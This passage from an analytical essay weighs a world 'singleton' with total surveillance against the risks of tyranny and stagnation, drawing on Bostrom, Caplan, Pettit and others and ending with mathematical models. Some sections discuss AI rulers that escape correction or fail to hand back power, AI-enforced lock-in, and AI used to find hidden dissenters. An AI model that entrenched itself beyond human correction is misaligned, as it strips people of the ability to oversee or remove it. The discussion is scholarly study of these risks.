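Somebody who put these at 50, 60 and 70 per cent would have to accept a probability of an evolutionary future of at least 21 per cent. If the chance of a world government rose from 50 to 80 per cent, the minimum would fall to 8.4 per cent. The percentages are only illustrations, and Assadi does not recommend any. The probability could be higher than the minimum because a world government might form and then fail to control competition, or break up. An evolutionary future would not have to be bad, since the definition requires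 only that almost nobody would have chosen it.

This is a serious objection to the view that rivalry can be trusted to produce progress, but it is a weaker argument for a singleton because it leaves two alternatives. Assadi describes how fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing in the 1970s by limiting the number of licences, dividing the sea into numbered spots, drawing lots for them and moving along one spot each day. They enforced the system themselves, with no outside power. States have managed something similar with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Assadi suggests that promoting such cooperation may be more promising than promoting a world government, which would increase the risk of global tyranny. Cooperation also restrains one harmful kind of competition while leaving the others alone.

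### Can permitted diversity correct the power that permits it?

Bostrom proposes that a good singleton make up for the loss of external correction by maintaining different societies inside itself. It could let one province abolish private property and another abolish taxes, and let people move between them. Assadi's definition allows this, because competition that somebody sets up on purpose, such as businesses competing for customers or politicians competing for votes, does not make a future evolutionary.

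A singleton could contain more diversity than the world does now. In a world of rivals, a society that gives up its army or works only two days a week may not stay independent for long. Some hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farming peoples could not reach them until ships improved. A singleton could protect every small community as the ocean protected those islanders. It could also allow more social experiments, because a failed one would not expose a society to invasion.

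But an experiment has to influence somebody to do any good. If the singleton rescued every failing province and discouraged people from moving, it would preserve many different societies, but their mistakes would rarely be corrected. And even when provinces do correct one another, they may be unable to correct the singleton.

| Means of correction | Between provinces | Against the singleton |
|---|---|---|
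| Others overtake it | Works if failing provinces can lose people and resources | Impossible, since whoever could overtake it would be a rival |
| Others intervene | The singleton can do this | Nobody can do this |
| People emigrate | Works if people may move freely | There is nowhere to go |
| New technology arrives | Works if provinces may share inventions | Works if the singleton adopts what provinces invent |
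| A better example inspires reform | Works | Works for local policies, if the singleton is willing to learn |

Switzerland gives some idea of what willing provinces can achieve. In 1959, Swiss men voted two to one against letting women vote in national elections. The canton of Vaud let women vote in its own elections that same year, other cantons followed, and in 1971 the men voted two to one in favour. The central authorities could also correct a canton, as the federal court did in 1990 when it overruled Appenzell Innerrhoden's refusal to let women vote in local affairs. But the Swiss could see that women voted in nearly every other country in Europe, so the cantons probably deserve only part of the credit. The men who had seen the change in their cantons also decided the national question, whereas a machine with fixed goals might have no reason to adopt a reform, however many provinces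 had succeeded with it.

A democratic singleton would do better. An opposition party would have a strong reason to look for the government's mistakes, and it could replace the people in office without threatening the supremacy of the world state. This is close to Popper's view that what matters most about a political system is whether people can remove bad rulers without bloodshed. Voters would still have no foreign governments to compare their own with, and the Cato Institute expects a world government to worsen voter ignorance. But they could compare provinces with one another and the government with its predecessors.

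Experiments in individual provinces would be least useful for judging the singleton's defining powers. A cautious singleton would not let one province live without cameras for fifty years to test whether the world needs total monitoring, because if one person really can destroy civilisation, they could do it from that province. It would refuse to let a province build minds above the intelligence limit for the same reason. The singleton could therefore learn a lot from its provinces about schools, taxes and marriage, but never discover that it was wrong about surveillance.

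A singleton might get some evidence in safer ways. It could count how many real plots its cameras had stopped, and how many of those its officers would have discovered anyway from tips or sales of dangerous materials. It could have trusted teams stage harmless mock attacks in places with fewer cameras. If officers still caught nearly all of them, it could remove more cameras and test again. A benevolent singleton would have good reason to do this, but nobody outside could force it to start or to publish the results.

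## Arguments over freedom, privacy and lasting tyranny

People living under a singleton would have to trust it a great deal, since nobody could force it to admit a mistake. Some critics think total monitoring would wrong people even if the ruler deserved their trust, so even a perfect guarantee against corruption would not make it acceptable. Others mainly doubt that a good ruler would stay good. If corruption is the only danger, an incorruptible ruler might watch everyone without harming anybody.

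### When the watcher is kind

Some of the harms Bostrom lists do not require a malicious ruler. People who believe everything they do is recorded may become guarded and conventional. They may avoid saying anything that could attract an outraged mob or hurt their chances of getting a job. People with unpopular beliefs or unusual ways of life could no longer protect themselves by staying anonymous.

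Imagine a man in a devout village who is losing his faith and wants to read a few sceptical books before he makes up his mind. The officials who can see him reading don't care about his religion and would never tell his neighbours. But he may still leave the books alone unless he is sure that this is true of them and of every later official who might open the recording.

A kind singleton could do a lot for someone who fears his neighbours. It could punish leaks, forbid employers to ask for recordings, and delete everything after a week. But quick deletion would hinder investigators who discover a plot and want to know whom the plotter met last year.

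### Freedom under a good master

The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that people can lose their freedom without anyone interfering with them. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as non-domination. One person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices without having to take account of the other's interests and opinions. A slave with a gentle master may go for years without an order or a beating, but he does as he likes only because his master lets him. In *Just Freedom* (2014), Pettit gives the example of Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, whose husband dotes on her and lets her do nearly anything. She is still unfree, in Pettit's view, because he could stop her whenever he chose.

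A benevolent singleton could be a gentle master to the whole world. Pettit thinks laws need not dominate people who share control over them on equal terms, so a democratic world republic might pass his test. Goertzel's AI Nanny, a proposed machine ruler with a fixed list of goals, would probably fail it because the people it governs could not change its goals or dismiss it.

The philosopher Matthew Kramer replied with a story about a gentle giant. The giant is so much stronger and cleverer than his neighbours that he could easily rule them, but he hates the idea and goes to live in a cave. Kramer argues that the giant does not make them any less free, because he is so unlikely to interfere. This seems right about the giant, but a singleton watches people and sometimes stops them.

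Pettit worries partly that people who live at someone's mercy learn to flatter them and to keep their own opinions quiet. Flattering a machine that cannot change its goals would be pointless, so this harm might be smaller under such a machine than under a human ruler, though people would still have no control over the machine.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described a different loss in the blog post *Free to Optimize* (2009). He starts from the legal practice of following precedent, which helps people plan their lives because they know how the courts will decide, even though earlier judges were not necessarily wiser. He thinks law should give people a predictable environment in which they can improve their own futures, and he would like a superintelligence to behave similarly. It could improve the background rules of the world, but if it kept intervening to improve individual lives,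 people would lose much of their power to shape their own.

Suppose a woman opens a restaurant. The singleton can see that it will fail, so it quietly sends her customers. Nobody has stopped her from doing anything, and she is happier than she would have been, but the restaurant's success is no longer really hers. Total monitoring would make this kind of help very tempting, because the singleton would foresee every mistake. A rule that it may intervene only against mass destruction would answer Yudkowsky's objection fairly well, but it would not fully answer Pettit's unless somebody other than the singleton could enforce it.

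### What people would gain

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, defended a world under surveillance in *Life in the Fishbowl* (2013), an essay for Aeon. He imagines walking home through a dark alley with drunk and threatening strangers close behind, and feeling safe because cameras cover the alley. In such a world, police could solve nearly every crime, and the cameras would also record the police. Countries could check that their rivals had disarmed, and doctors could trace an epidemic from its first cases.

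Bostrom similarly argues that courts could use milder punishments if criminals almost always got caught. Strangers could also do business or share a house with less fear, which might make new kinds of cooperation possible. Someone who can now safely rent out a spare room would care little about the objection that relying on a camera isn't really trust.

Some of these gains are gains in freedom. A woman who is afraid to go out at night is less free than one who isn't. Pettit recognises that private individuals can dominate one another, and a violent husband has more immediate power over his wife than most governments do. If monitoring would reliably expose him, it would free her from his power but put them both under the power of whoever controls the monitoring. So the dispute is partly about which kind of domination is worse. The answer may differ between someone whose main danger is at home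 and someone whose beliefs the majority hates.

The benefits Armstrong describes also vary in how much monitoring they require. For example, a camera in the alley is enough to deter the strangers there, without tracking them after they leave.

### A thousand innocent people for each plotter

Plotters are so rare that even an error rate of one in 10,000 would mean about a hundred innocent suspects for each of them. More generally, let p be the share of people who are plotters, s the share of plotters whom the system catches, and f the share of innocent people whom it flags by mistake. Then

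innocent people flagged per plotter caught = f(1 − p) / (s p)

If there were 8,000 plotters among 8 billion people, a system that caught every plotter and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of everyone else would flag about 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for each plotter. About 99.9 per cent of the people it flagged would therefore be innocent. To flag only one innocent person per plotter, the system would have to wrongly flag only one innocent person in a million.

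These numbers are for a single check of the whole population, but total monitoring is continuous. If the false-alarm rate is 0.1 per cent per year, and mistakes fall on people at random, about 8 per cent of innocent people will face at least one false alarm in 80 years. If the rate is 0.1 per cent per day, about 31 per cent will face at least one in a single year.

The harm from false alarms depends on how the authorities respond to them. Detaining 8 million innocent people would be monstrous. If an officer instead spent ten minutes asking each person what was going on, 8 million alarms a day would take about 167,000 officers working eight-hour shifts. The world could easily afford that, and most people would probably get used to the questioning.

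A second check by officers would help. If they clear 99 per cent of the innocent people and none of the plotters, 80,000 innocent people remain under suspicion, or ten per plotter. But this assumes that the officers' mistakes are independent of the software's. Both may flag a chemistry teacher who stores odd substances in the garage, for the same reason, and may do so again every month.

The singleton could also set the software to flag fewer people, but it would then miss more plotters. If it missed 1 per cent, 80 plotters would remain free, and in the scenarios that best justify total monitoring, one is enough to cause a catastrophe. The singleton would therefore have a strong reason to accept many false alarms. People would learn what triggers the system and avoid it. Some might give up chemistry as a hobby, and others might stop reading about epidemics. The false alarms would add to the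 conformity that worries Bostrom, even if officers treated everyone politely.

### Caplan on how tyrannies end

Caplan also made the best-known argument that a world government could become a lasting tyranny, in *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008, edited by Bostrom and Ćirković). He uses "totalitarian" for states that try to remake human nature by force, such as Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union under Stalin and China under Mao. None stayed totalitarian for long, and Caplan asks whether this was inevitable or lucky.

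Caplan thinks it was largely luck that totalitarianism did not last in Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and Maoist China. The Nazis lost power only because foreign armies defeated them. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, and their regimes were very secure even while millions of their subjects starved. Reform came when conditions were comparatively good. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese farmers return to something like private farming, and Gorbachev's modest reforms got out of his control. Caplan concludes that the regimes softened because new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice so many lives and so much wealth.

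He attributes this change of heart mainly to foreign influences, which a world government could shut out. New technology could make succession even safer for the regime. Brain scans might detect secret sceptics in the ruling party, genetic screening might keep independent-minded people out of it, and longer lifespans might let a dictator rule for centuries.

Caplan does not think that better surveillance would make totalitarianism last longer. The Soviet Union after Stalin kept its people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The main threat to the regime came from sceptics near the top, whose unspoken opinions surveillance could not have detected.

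This was more reassuring in 2008 than it is now. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, warned that powerful AI might read and make sense of all the world's electronic communications. A government could then list everyone who disagreed with it, including people who had never said so openly. If Amodei is right, ordinary surveillance could find hidden dissenters, as Caplan expected brain scans to do. Amodei wants democracies to ban themselves from using AI this way against their own citizens, though he also wants them to stay ahead of autocracies in building powerful AI.

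Caplan put numbers on the danger that a totalitarian world government will arise within 1,000 years and then last for at least another 1,000.

| What happens | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| No condition: his overall estimate | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
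| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

In the last two rows, the estimated probability of tyranny is 250 times as high with a single world state, but most of that difference follows from the definition, since a totalitarian government can hardly rule the world while the world has as many countries as it does now. The 25 per cent estimate is more informative, because it shows that Caplan, a firm opponent of world government, thought even a single world state would probably avoid lasting totalitarianism.

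His numbers also limit the probability he could have given to such a state. Let q be the probability that the number of countries falls to one, and suppose every other outcome carries a risk of at least 0.1 per cent. Then 0.05 ≥ 0.25q + 0.001(1 − q), so q is at most about 20 per cent.

Caplan offers all this as guesswork. In a 2008 Econlib post, he added that he had never lost sleep over the possibility that campaigns against global warming and asteroids would end in totalitarianism.

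Bostrom suggested to Caplan in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system. Caplan agreed that any world government would begin democratically, but thought there was at least a modest chance that it would turn totalitarian later, with no free country left as a safety valve. Bostrom thinks it possible that one country could subdue the rest through a technological breakthrough, but Caplan found this highly implausible because modern communications would spread the breakthrough too quickly. That objection looks weaker if AI can speed up its own improvement, since rivals might then learn the method and still never catch up.

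### Lock-in through AI

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence would make it technically possible to preserve detailed goals almost perfectly, and to build institutions that competently pursue them for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

Human institutions drift because their founders die and later generations reinterpret the rules. Digital minds need not die, so an institution could store many copies of the minds that understand its founding aims and run one to settle a dispute over a rule's meaning. It could also compare the copies to find and repair damage. If each of three copies has a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given place, the chance that at least two have an error there is only about three in a trillion.

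The argument assumes that engineers can make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people give them, and that no outside power is strong enough to break up the institution. A singleton meets the second condition by definition, unless it encounters an alien civilisation.

Lock-in would not always be bad, since the same methods could be used to permanently forbid slavery or protect a right to leave one's province. Caplan's analysis also applies to good rulers, because some of a kind government's successors may not be kind. A benevolent singleton would therefore want the same technologies that Caplan fears, although they would also preserve its mistakes.

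Bostrom's compromise is to build a surveillance system early and leave it mostly switched off. This risks what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". A trustworthy government may for decades use the cameras only with a warrant, but a later one that panics or seizes power will already have them available. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who warned that such a system would be hard to dismantle.

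Bostrom replies that refusing to build a monitoring system may not be safer. If a city is destroyed, frightened governments might hurriedly put together a much worse system, which a careful project begun in calm times could prevent. This is plausible if people would accept the careful version as a substitute. But Bostrom also notes that a system with democratic safeguards might inspire imitations without them.

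### Nowhere else to go

Immanuel Kant wanted perpetual peace but opposed merging all states into one. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he wrote that laws lose their force as a government extends its reach, and that a "soulless despotism" would destroy the seeds of goodness and finally collapse into anarchy. He preferred a federation of free states.

The despotism Kant feared at least comes to an end, because distance weakens it. An eighteenth-century king had little idea what his officials were doing a thousand miles away, while a singleton with total monitoring could watch them all day. Such monitoring would address Kant's worry about anarchy, but it would also make despotism harder to end.

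The law professor Ilya Somin, who wrote the Cato Institute's case against world government, is most concerned about people's ability to leave their country. Emigration is a way to correct bad governments, but it also protects the people who leave, even if the dictatorship they escape never changes. Somin also thinks that people choose a country more carefully than they vote, because one vote almost never decides an election, while moving nearly always changes a person's life.

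Somin admits that a world government might help people move by removing the barriers that states now put up. This matters because many of the people who most need to leave their country have nowhere that will take them. Under a benevolent singleton, they might gain a great deal of choice over their local laws but lose any chance of escaping the central power.

Somin also supposes that a democratic world government has a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming a dictatorship, and says that this adds up to 37 per cent over a century. But 37 per cent is roughly the chance that the democracy survives (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The chance of dictatorship is about 63 per cent, so his argument is stronger than he realised. The annual risk would have to be about 0.1 per cent to keep the risk over a century below 10 per cent.

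The chance of recovering from dictatorship matters as much as the chance of falling into it. Suppose, for illustration, that democracies become dictatorships at a rate of 1 per cent a year and dictatorships become democratic again at 4 per cent. In the long run, a country would spend about a fifth of its time under dictatorship. If monitoring and the lack of outside help cut the recovery rate to 0.01 per cent, that share would rise to about 99 per cent. A singleton could therefore be much more dangerous than an ordinary state even if it were no more likely to become a dictatorship.

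### Fear of catastrophe

Caplan thought exaggerated fears of doomsday might lead people to accept a world government, which could become a greater disaster than the one they feared. He granted that if humanity really is doomed without drastic action, a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. But he argued that people have often been wrong about what was intolerable. In the twentieth century, many countries grew rich without doing anything special about poverty, while some that took extreme measures against it suffered famines.

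The investor Peter Thiel made a similar charge in religious language in a 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of The New York Times. Thiel suggested that the Antichrist would come to power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising peace and safety. He argued that people frightened of nuclear war, climate change and AI would accept a one-world state that stopped science to keep them safe. Douthat pointed out that Thiel had invested heavily in AI and military technology and co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, and suggested that he might be building the tools such a ruler would use. Thiel denied doing so.

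Thiel is right that a would-be tyrant would find fear of extinction very useful, but the fear may still be justified. Bostrom also expects strong policing to make continued research safe. Neither he nor Thiel wants to stop science, but they disagree about what a world authority would do with it.

*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, takes a milder view. It says that international bodies that monitor dangerous technologies might centralise power, and that totalitarians might capture them. But it judges such outcomes not particularly likely, because a regime that tried to make its rule permanent would face hard technical problems and resistance from both its citizens and the rest of the world. A singleton would face no outside resistance, so only the technical problems and the resistance from citizens apply to it.

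Ćirković, the astronomer who proposed mapping possible inventions, fears that monitoring could produce the people it is meant to stop. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye, a brilliant astrophysics student, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. She comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism has radicalised a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. Surveillance that slowly becomes oppressive would then create more such people, which would seem to justify still more surveillance.

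He offers no data, and the novel is mixed evidence. Ye's main collaborator is an American billionaire who turned against humanity because of radical environmentalism, not tyranny. The size of the effect also matters. If monitoring stops 99 per cent of plotters, it lowers the number who get through unless it makes plotters a hundred times as common. If it stops only half of them, doubling their number cancels the benefit. The vicious circle is therefore most dangerous while a system is harsh and not yet very effective. A kind singleton might largely avoid it, although some people would probably hate even a kind one.

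### Could secure power make a ruler better?

In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, Seth Herd argues that *competing* for power corrupts people, and that "secure power probably purifies". Nearly everyone else in this dispute assumes that great power is bad for the person who holds it.

Past rulers often expected their enemies to kill them and their families if they lost power. Their advisers lied to them, and they could become richer only by taking from their subjects. A person with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would have none of these problems. They could make everyone wealthy at almost no cost to themselves and get an honest answer to any question. Herd thinks most people wish others more good than harm, and that centuries of safety and reflection would make them kinder.

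Herd supports this with examples of rulers who did harm through greed or ignorance. Russian nobles mostly exploited their serfs for money, not out of cruelty. Herd says everything he knows about the serfs came from asking AI models, so the evidence for this example is thin. A Soviet party chief promised to triple meat production, and met his target by slaughtering so many animals that production later collapsed.

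Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome under one such ruler at 90 to 99 per cent, and the chance of a very bad one at 1 to 10 per cent. He stresses that he is unsure, and would rather slow AI down if people could manage it. He argues for concentrated power mainly by pointing to the dangers of the alternative, in which many people control AI systems that could invent new weapons. Defence would then have to beat attack in every field, for ever. Preventing an attack would probably take a global panopticon, and whoever ran it would hold the concentrated power people had hoped to avoid.

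That last argument is strong against giving everybody an AI that can invent weapons of mass destruction, but weaker against sharing power among a few governments or institutions. Herd himself thinks a small cooperative group would probably be safer than one person.

The psychology is more doubtful. A reader objected that people who hurt others whenever it is profitable are not good people with bad incentives. Herd answered that most powerful people still have more empathy than sadism, and that profit would no longer matter. But King Leopold II of Belgium, whom Herd mentions for his greed, treated the Congolese far worse than his Belgian subjects. He ruled Belgium under a constitution and the Congo as his private property, so the difference may have had as much to do with what his subjects could do to him as with what he wanted from them.

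A secure ruler could also tell the AI to stop criticising them. Herd thinks giving that order would feel like weakness to the kind of person who seizes power, though he concedes that leaders tend to collect flatterers. Even if he is right about most people, a risk of 1 to 10 per cent is large when the world has one ruler whom nobody can replace.

### Splitting the power to look

If nobody can guarantee good rulers, designers might try to build a monitoring system that bad rulers cannot easily misuse. Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must consent before the system can operate, and officials see only the facts they need.

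Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, explain how this could work. A bomb-sniffing dog, for example, can indicate that a suitcase is dangerous without revealing what else is inside. Most surveillance lacks this precision. A video that shows whether a suspect entered a shop also shows everybody else who did. Once somebody has a copy, the people in the video can't control what happens to it. A supervisor can check for misuse only by seeing the private material too, and then somebody has to check that the supervisor doesn't misuse it.

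Cryptography can reduce all of these problems. Computers can analyse encrypted data without decrypting it, so software could look for signs of bomb-making while the people who run it see only an alarm. Auditors could test whether the software treats some groups unfairly without seeing anyone's recordings.

A secret key can also be split among several people. For example, three people can share the number 7 by holding the digits 4, 9 and 4, which add up to 17. The first two digits are random, and the third is chosen so that the total ends in 7. Any two people who combine their digits still know nothing about the secret. More elaborate schemes let any three of five people recover a key.

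Requiring more people to agree before a recording is opened protects privacy but slows access. Suppose each of five keyholders has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt and a 5 per cent chance of being out of reach in an emergency, all independently. If all five must agree, the chance that corrupt keyholders can open a recording by themselves is 1 in 100,000, but honest officers will fail to open one in an emergency about 23 per cent of the time. If any three are enough, the chance of corrupt access rises to 0.9 per cent, but honest officers fail only 0.1 per cent of the time.

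The keyholders are a real check only if they can act independently, and for that they must be able to refuse the singleton and survive. A singleton could appoint all five, threaten them, or install a second set of cameras with no encryption. Independence is easiest to imagine if the singleton is a republic with divided powers, in which the public chooses some of the keyholders. This might even satisfy Pettit, because the people under observation would then share control of the observers.

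Trask and colleagues also warn that a system can enforce bad rules perfectly. Someone has to decide what the software looks for, and a ruler could use the same cryptography to search for heretics without seeing an innocent person's face. Trask and colleagues add that nothing can truly solve the copying problem, and that in 2020 some of the methods were slow and lacked general-purpose software.

### Letting everybody watch

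The writer David Brin prefers surveillance that is open to everyone. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), he imagines two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police can see the pictures, while in the other anybody can look through any camera, including those in the police station. Brin thinks that cameras are coming in any case, and that people will be freer if they can watch the powerful in return.

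Mutual transparency would make it hard to hide corruption. It would not protect the man with the sceptical books from his neighbours, though, because they could now watch him. A camera in a biology laboratory might also show millions of viewers how to make a pathogen.

A further objection, raised by the security expert Bruce Schneier in 2008, is that when a police officer and a citizen each learn something about the other, the officer can do far more with the information. The problem would be greatest under a singleton. Its subjects might watch their ruler commit a crime and still have no court or army that could respond, so seeing the abuse would be of little use to them.

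### Watching only what is dangerous

A third approach is to watch fewer things. Bostrom proposes better tracking of biologists' materials and equipment, stricter checks on who buys them, and protection for whistleblowers. He also mentions a version of the Panopticon in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" must wear the tags. Nearly everybody would keep their privacy, and the false alarms would fall on a much smaller group. If inspectors watched a million laboratory workers instead of 8 billion people, an error rate of 0.1 per cent would produce 1,000 false alarms instead of 8 million.

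This approach works as long as dangerous acts require something unusual, such as a rare material or years of training. Bostrom warns that this protection may be temporary, because methods that start in a few laboratories tend to become easier and cheaper. A list of suspicious people would also miss anyone who had shown no sign of being dangerous.

Limits on monitoring may not last either. Somin observes that the central governments of the United States, Canada and Australia have gained power over time, often during emergencies, despite constitutions meant to restrain them. A singleton that began by monitoring laboratories might expand its surveillance after the first serious attack and never reverse the expansion. It could lower this risk by giving every expansion an end date and requiring a new vote to renew it, but only if voters could refuse and enforce their refusal.

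## Mathematical models of the trade-off

Whether a singleton's protection against catastrophe is worth the risk of tyranny and stagnation depends on quantities that nobody has measured. A calculation can still show which quantities matter most and how much they would have to change to reverse the conclusion.

### How many states are best?

*On the Number and Size of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 1997) models the ideal number of countries as a trade-off. A large country costs each taxpayer less because more people share the fixed costs of things like courts and embassies. But it also contains people who want different things from their government and must all live under the same laws.

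The model spreads the world's population evenly along a line of length 1. A person's position can stand for where they live or for which policies they prefer. Each country has one government, in the middle of its stretch of the line, and people get less out of it the further away they are. The efficient number of countries, the one that gives the largest total benefit, is

N* = √(ga / 4k)

Here g is the benefit a person gets from a government that suits them perfectly, a is the share of that benefit they lose per unit of distance, and k is the fixed cost of running one government. If N* is not a whole number, the best choice is one of the whole numbers on either side.

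The formula comes from adding two costs. With N equal countries, the average person is 1/(4N) away from their government. The world loses ga/(4N) because governments don't suit everyone, and pays kN to run them. One state therefore costs ga/4 + k, and two states cost ga/8 + 2k. One state is better than two or any larger number if ga/k is less than 8. For example, if ga is 160 and k is 10, one state costs 50, two cost 40 and three cost about 43, so two is best. If people agreed more and ga fell to 60, one state would cost 25 and two would cost 27.5.

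The formula uses the same cost, k, for every government, but a world state would not need an army to defend it against other states. Suppose ga is 120 and k is 10, so that one state costs 40 and two cost 35. If 6 of the 10 units in k are spent on defence against other states, a world state would save them and cost 34, which is less than the cost of two states. The argument about arms races would enter the model in roughly this way.

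The best size for a country also depends on how much its government does. Staal (2006), *Country size and publicly provided goods*, allows larger countries to provide more public services, and finds that a general rise in public spending reduces the best size. When a government does more, people care more that it does things their way. By that logic, a singleton that only prevents catastrophes is easier to justify than one that also runs the schools.

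Trade alone would probably not justify a world state. *A Linear Model of Geopolitics* (Li and Zhang, 2026) treats the world as a line and solves for trade and borders together, assuming that trade is cheaper inside a country than across a border. The cost of governing rises in proportion to a state's size, but the gain from adding one more strip of land falls to zero as the border approaches the end of the line. So in this model no state grows to cover the whole line, however expensive foreign trade is.

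### Borders that people would vote for

People might vote against a world state even if it were efficient. Spolaore (2012), in *The Economics of Political Borders*, explains why with three equal regions, North, Centre and South. In an example with invented numbers, a separate government costs each person 300 dollars a year and a shared one costs 100. A union would therefore save everybody 200 dollars, but it would adopt the Centre's policies, which people in the North and South dislike as much as losing 250 dollars. They would vote to leave, even though for every three people, one from each region, the union saves 600 dollars and causes only 500 dollars' worth of dissatisfaction.

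The Centre could pay the other regions to stay, but it might stop paying once they had joined. Spolaore's example of a promise with outside backing comes from Bolzano, a German-speaking province of Italy. A 1971 treaty between Italy and Austria promised the province more autonomy and sent disputes to the International Court of Justice. A province of a singleton could not get such a guarantee, because there would be no foreign country to sign the treaty.

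In the larger model, majority voting produces too many countries whenever ga/k is above 50. If it is 100, the efficient number is five, but voters end up with seven. *Coalitional Stability and Economic Efficiency* (Dahm, 2002) shows that this depends on the voting rule. If changes to borders needed a two-thirds majority in each country, a world of five countries would also be an equilibrium, because no proposal to change it would pass.

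Dictators make the opposite mistake. According to Spolaore, they prefer states that are too large because they live off taxes and ignore most of their subjects' wishes. So the existence of about 200 countries does not show that 200 is a good number, and emperors' desire to rule the world is even weaker evidence about whether a single state would be good.

### A break-even calculation

None of these models includes the danger that civilisation will end, which is the main reason people give for total monitoring. A simple illustration with invented numbers can include it.

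In a simple model, the risk of a catastrophe that ends civilisation is 0.1 per cent a year without a singleton and 0.01 per cent a year with one. A singleton also adds a one-off chance q of permanent tyranny, which counts as worthless. Civilisation has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 years without a singleton (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and about a 90 per cent chance with one (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰).

Let m be the chance of survival without a singleton, s the chance with one, and v the value of a future under a good singleton as a fraction of what it would otherwise have been. The singleton is the better choice if (1 − q)sv is greater than m, or

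q < 1 − m / (sv)

Without stagnation, v is 1 and the singleton is the better option if the chance of tyranny is below about 59 per cent. If stagnation halves the value of the future, v is 0.5 and the threshold falls to about 19 per cent. Caplan's guess for a single world state, a 25 per cent chance of a tyranny lasting at least 1,000 years, lies between the two thresholds.

| Time horizon | Survival without a singleton | Survival with one | Singleton wins if q is below | The same, if stagnation halves the value |
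|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 90% | 99% | 9% | Never wins |
| 1,000 years | 37% | 90% | 59% | 19% |
| 10,000 years | 0.005% | 37% | 99.99% | 99.98% |

In this illustration, a singleton that caused stagnation would not be worth having over a century, even if it could never become a tyranny. It would be worth having over 10,000 years, even if tyranny were almost certain. The second result is hard to believe, which is a reason to distrust the illustration.

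### Why the time horizon matters so much

The chance of tyranny applies only once, while the singleton reduces risk every year. The singleton raises the chance of survival by only about 9 percentage points over the first century, but by 54 points over 1,000 years. If stagnation halves the value of the future, the singleton needs about 770 years to make up for that loss, even with no chance of tyranny.

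This assumes that the danger without a singleton is constant. Suppose instead that it is 0.1 per cent a year for one century and then falls to 0.01 per cent because people invent good defences. The singleton's advantage stops growing after the first century, so the threshold depends more on how long the higher danger lasts than on how far ahead one looks. It is about 9 per cent over either 1,000 years or a million.

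Some writers think we live in a "time of perils", a few dangerous centuries after which the risk of extinction will fall permanently. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, argue that world governance would help end this period by making wars and arms races between great powers less likely. They mention the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that humanity has a one-in-six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If that risk stayed the same every century, the total over 1,000 years would be 84 per cent. It would then be worth accepting a chance of tyranny of up to about 81 per cent for a singleton that cut the risk in each century to a tenth. But Jebari and Adler's world governance could be a voluntary union of sovereign states. If such a union could remove most of the danger, a singleton would have much less left to remove.

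The threshold also depends on the risk of tyranny arising only once. If a good singleton could instead become a permanent tyranny in any year, the annual chance would have to stay below about 0.09 per cent, or the singleton would do worse than the alternative over any period. Somin supposed an annual chance of 1 per cent for a democratic world government, which is more than ten times too high unless people could recover from the dictatorship.

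Another hidden choice is to count only whether civilisation is alive and free at the end, rather than every good year along the way. If good years are counted over 1,000 years, the world without a singleton averages about 632, and the world with one averages about 952 if it escapes tyranny. The threshold then falls from 59 to 34 per cent. If stagnation makes each year under the singleton half as good, its total is worth only 476 full years and it loses at any q. It would need a little over 1,800 years to catch up. It isn't obvious which method is right. Counting years seems better if what matters is how people's lives go, while counting only survival seems better if nearly all the value lies in a far longer future that civilisation has to reach.

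### Temporary delay and permanent loss

For people who care about that longer future, a slow start may hardly matter. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many possible lives are lost by delaying the settlement of space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If technology could use each star to perform 10⁴² computer operations a second, and simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations a second, about 10³⁸ possible lives are lost with each century of delay. Even counting only biological humans, the loss is over ten trillion possible lives for every second of delay.

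Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than hurrying, because galaxies last for billions of years, while people could realistically speed up or slow down development only by years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, 1 per cent of it is 10 million years, so Bostrom reckons that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By this standard, a singleton that held civilisation back for 1,000 years and then let it develop freely would lose a millionth of the future. It would be worth having if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.0001 percentage points and added no other danger.

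A few centuries of delay are short compared with the life of a galaxy, but waiting longer never makes up for permanent stagnation. Bostrom counts such stagnation as an existential risk if it is drastic enough. On this view, a singleton that permanently halved the value of the future would do as much harm as a 50 per cent chance of extinction. Goertzel's AI Nanny, which has to hand over power within 200 years, would cause a trivial delay if it did so on time, but possibly a permanent loss if it didn't.

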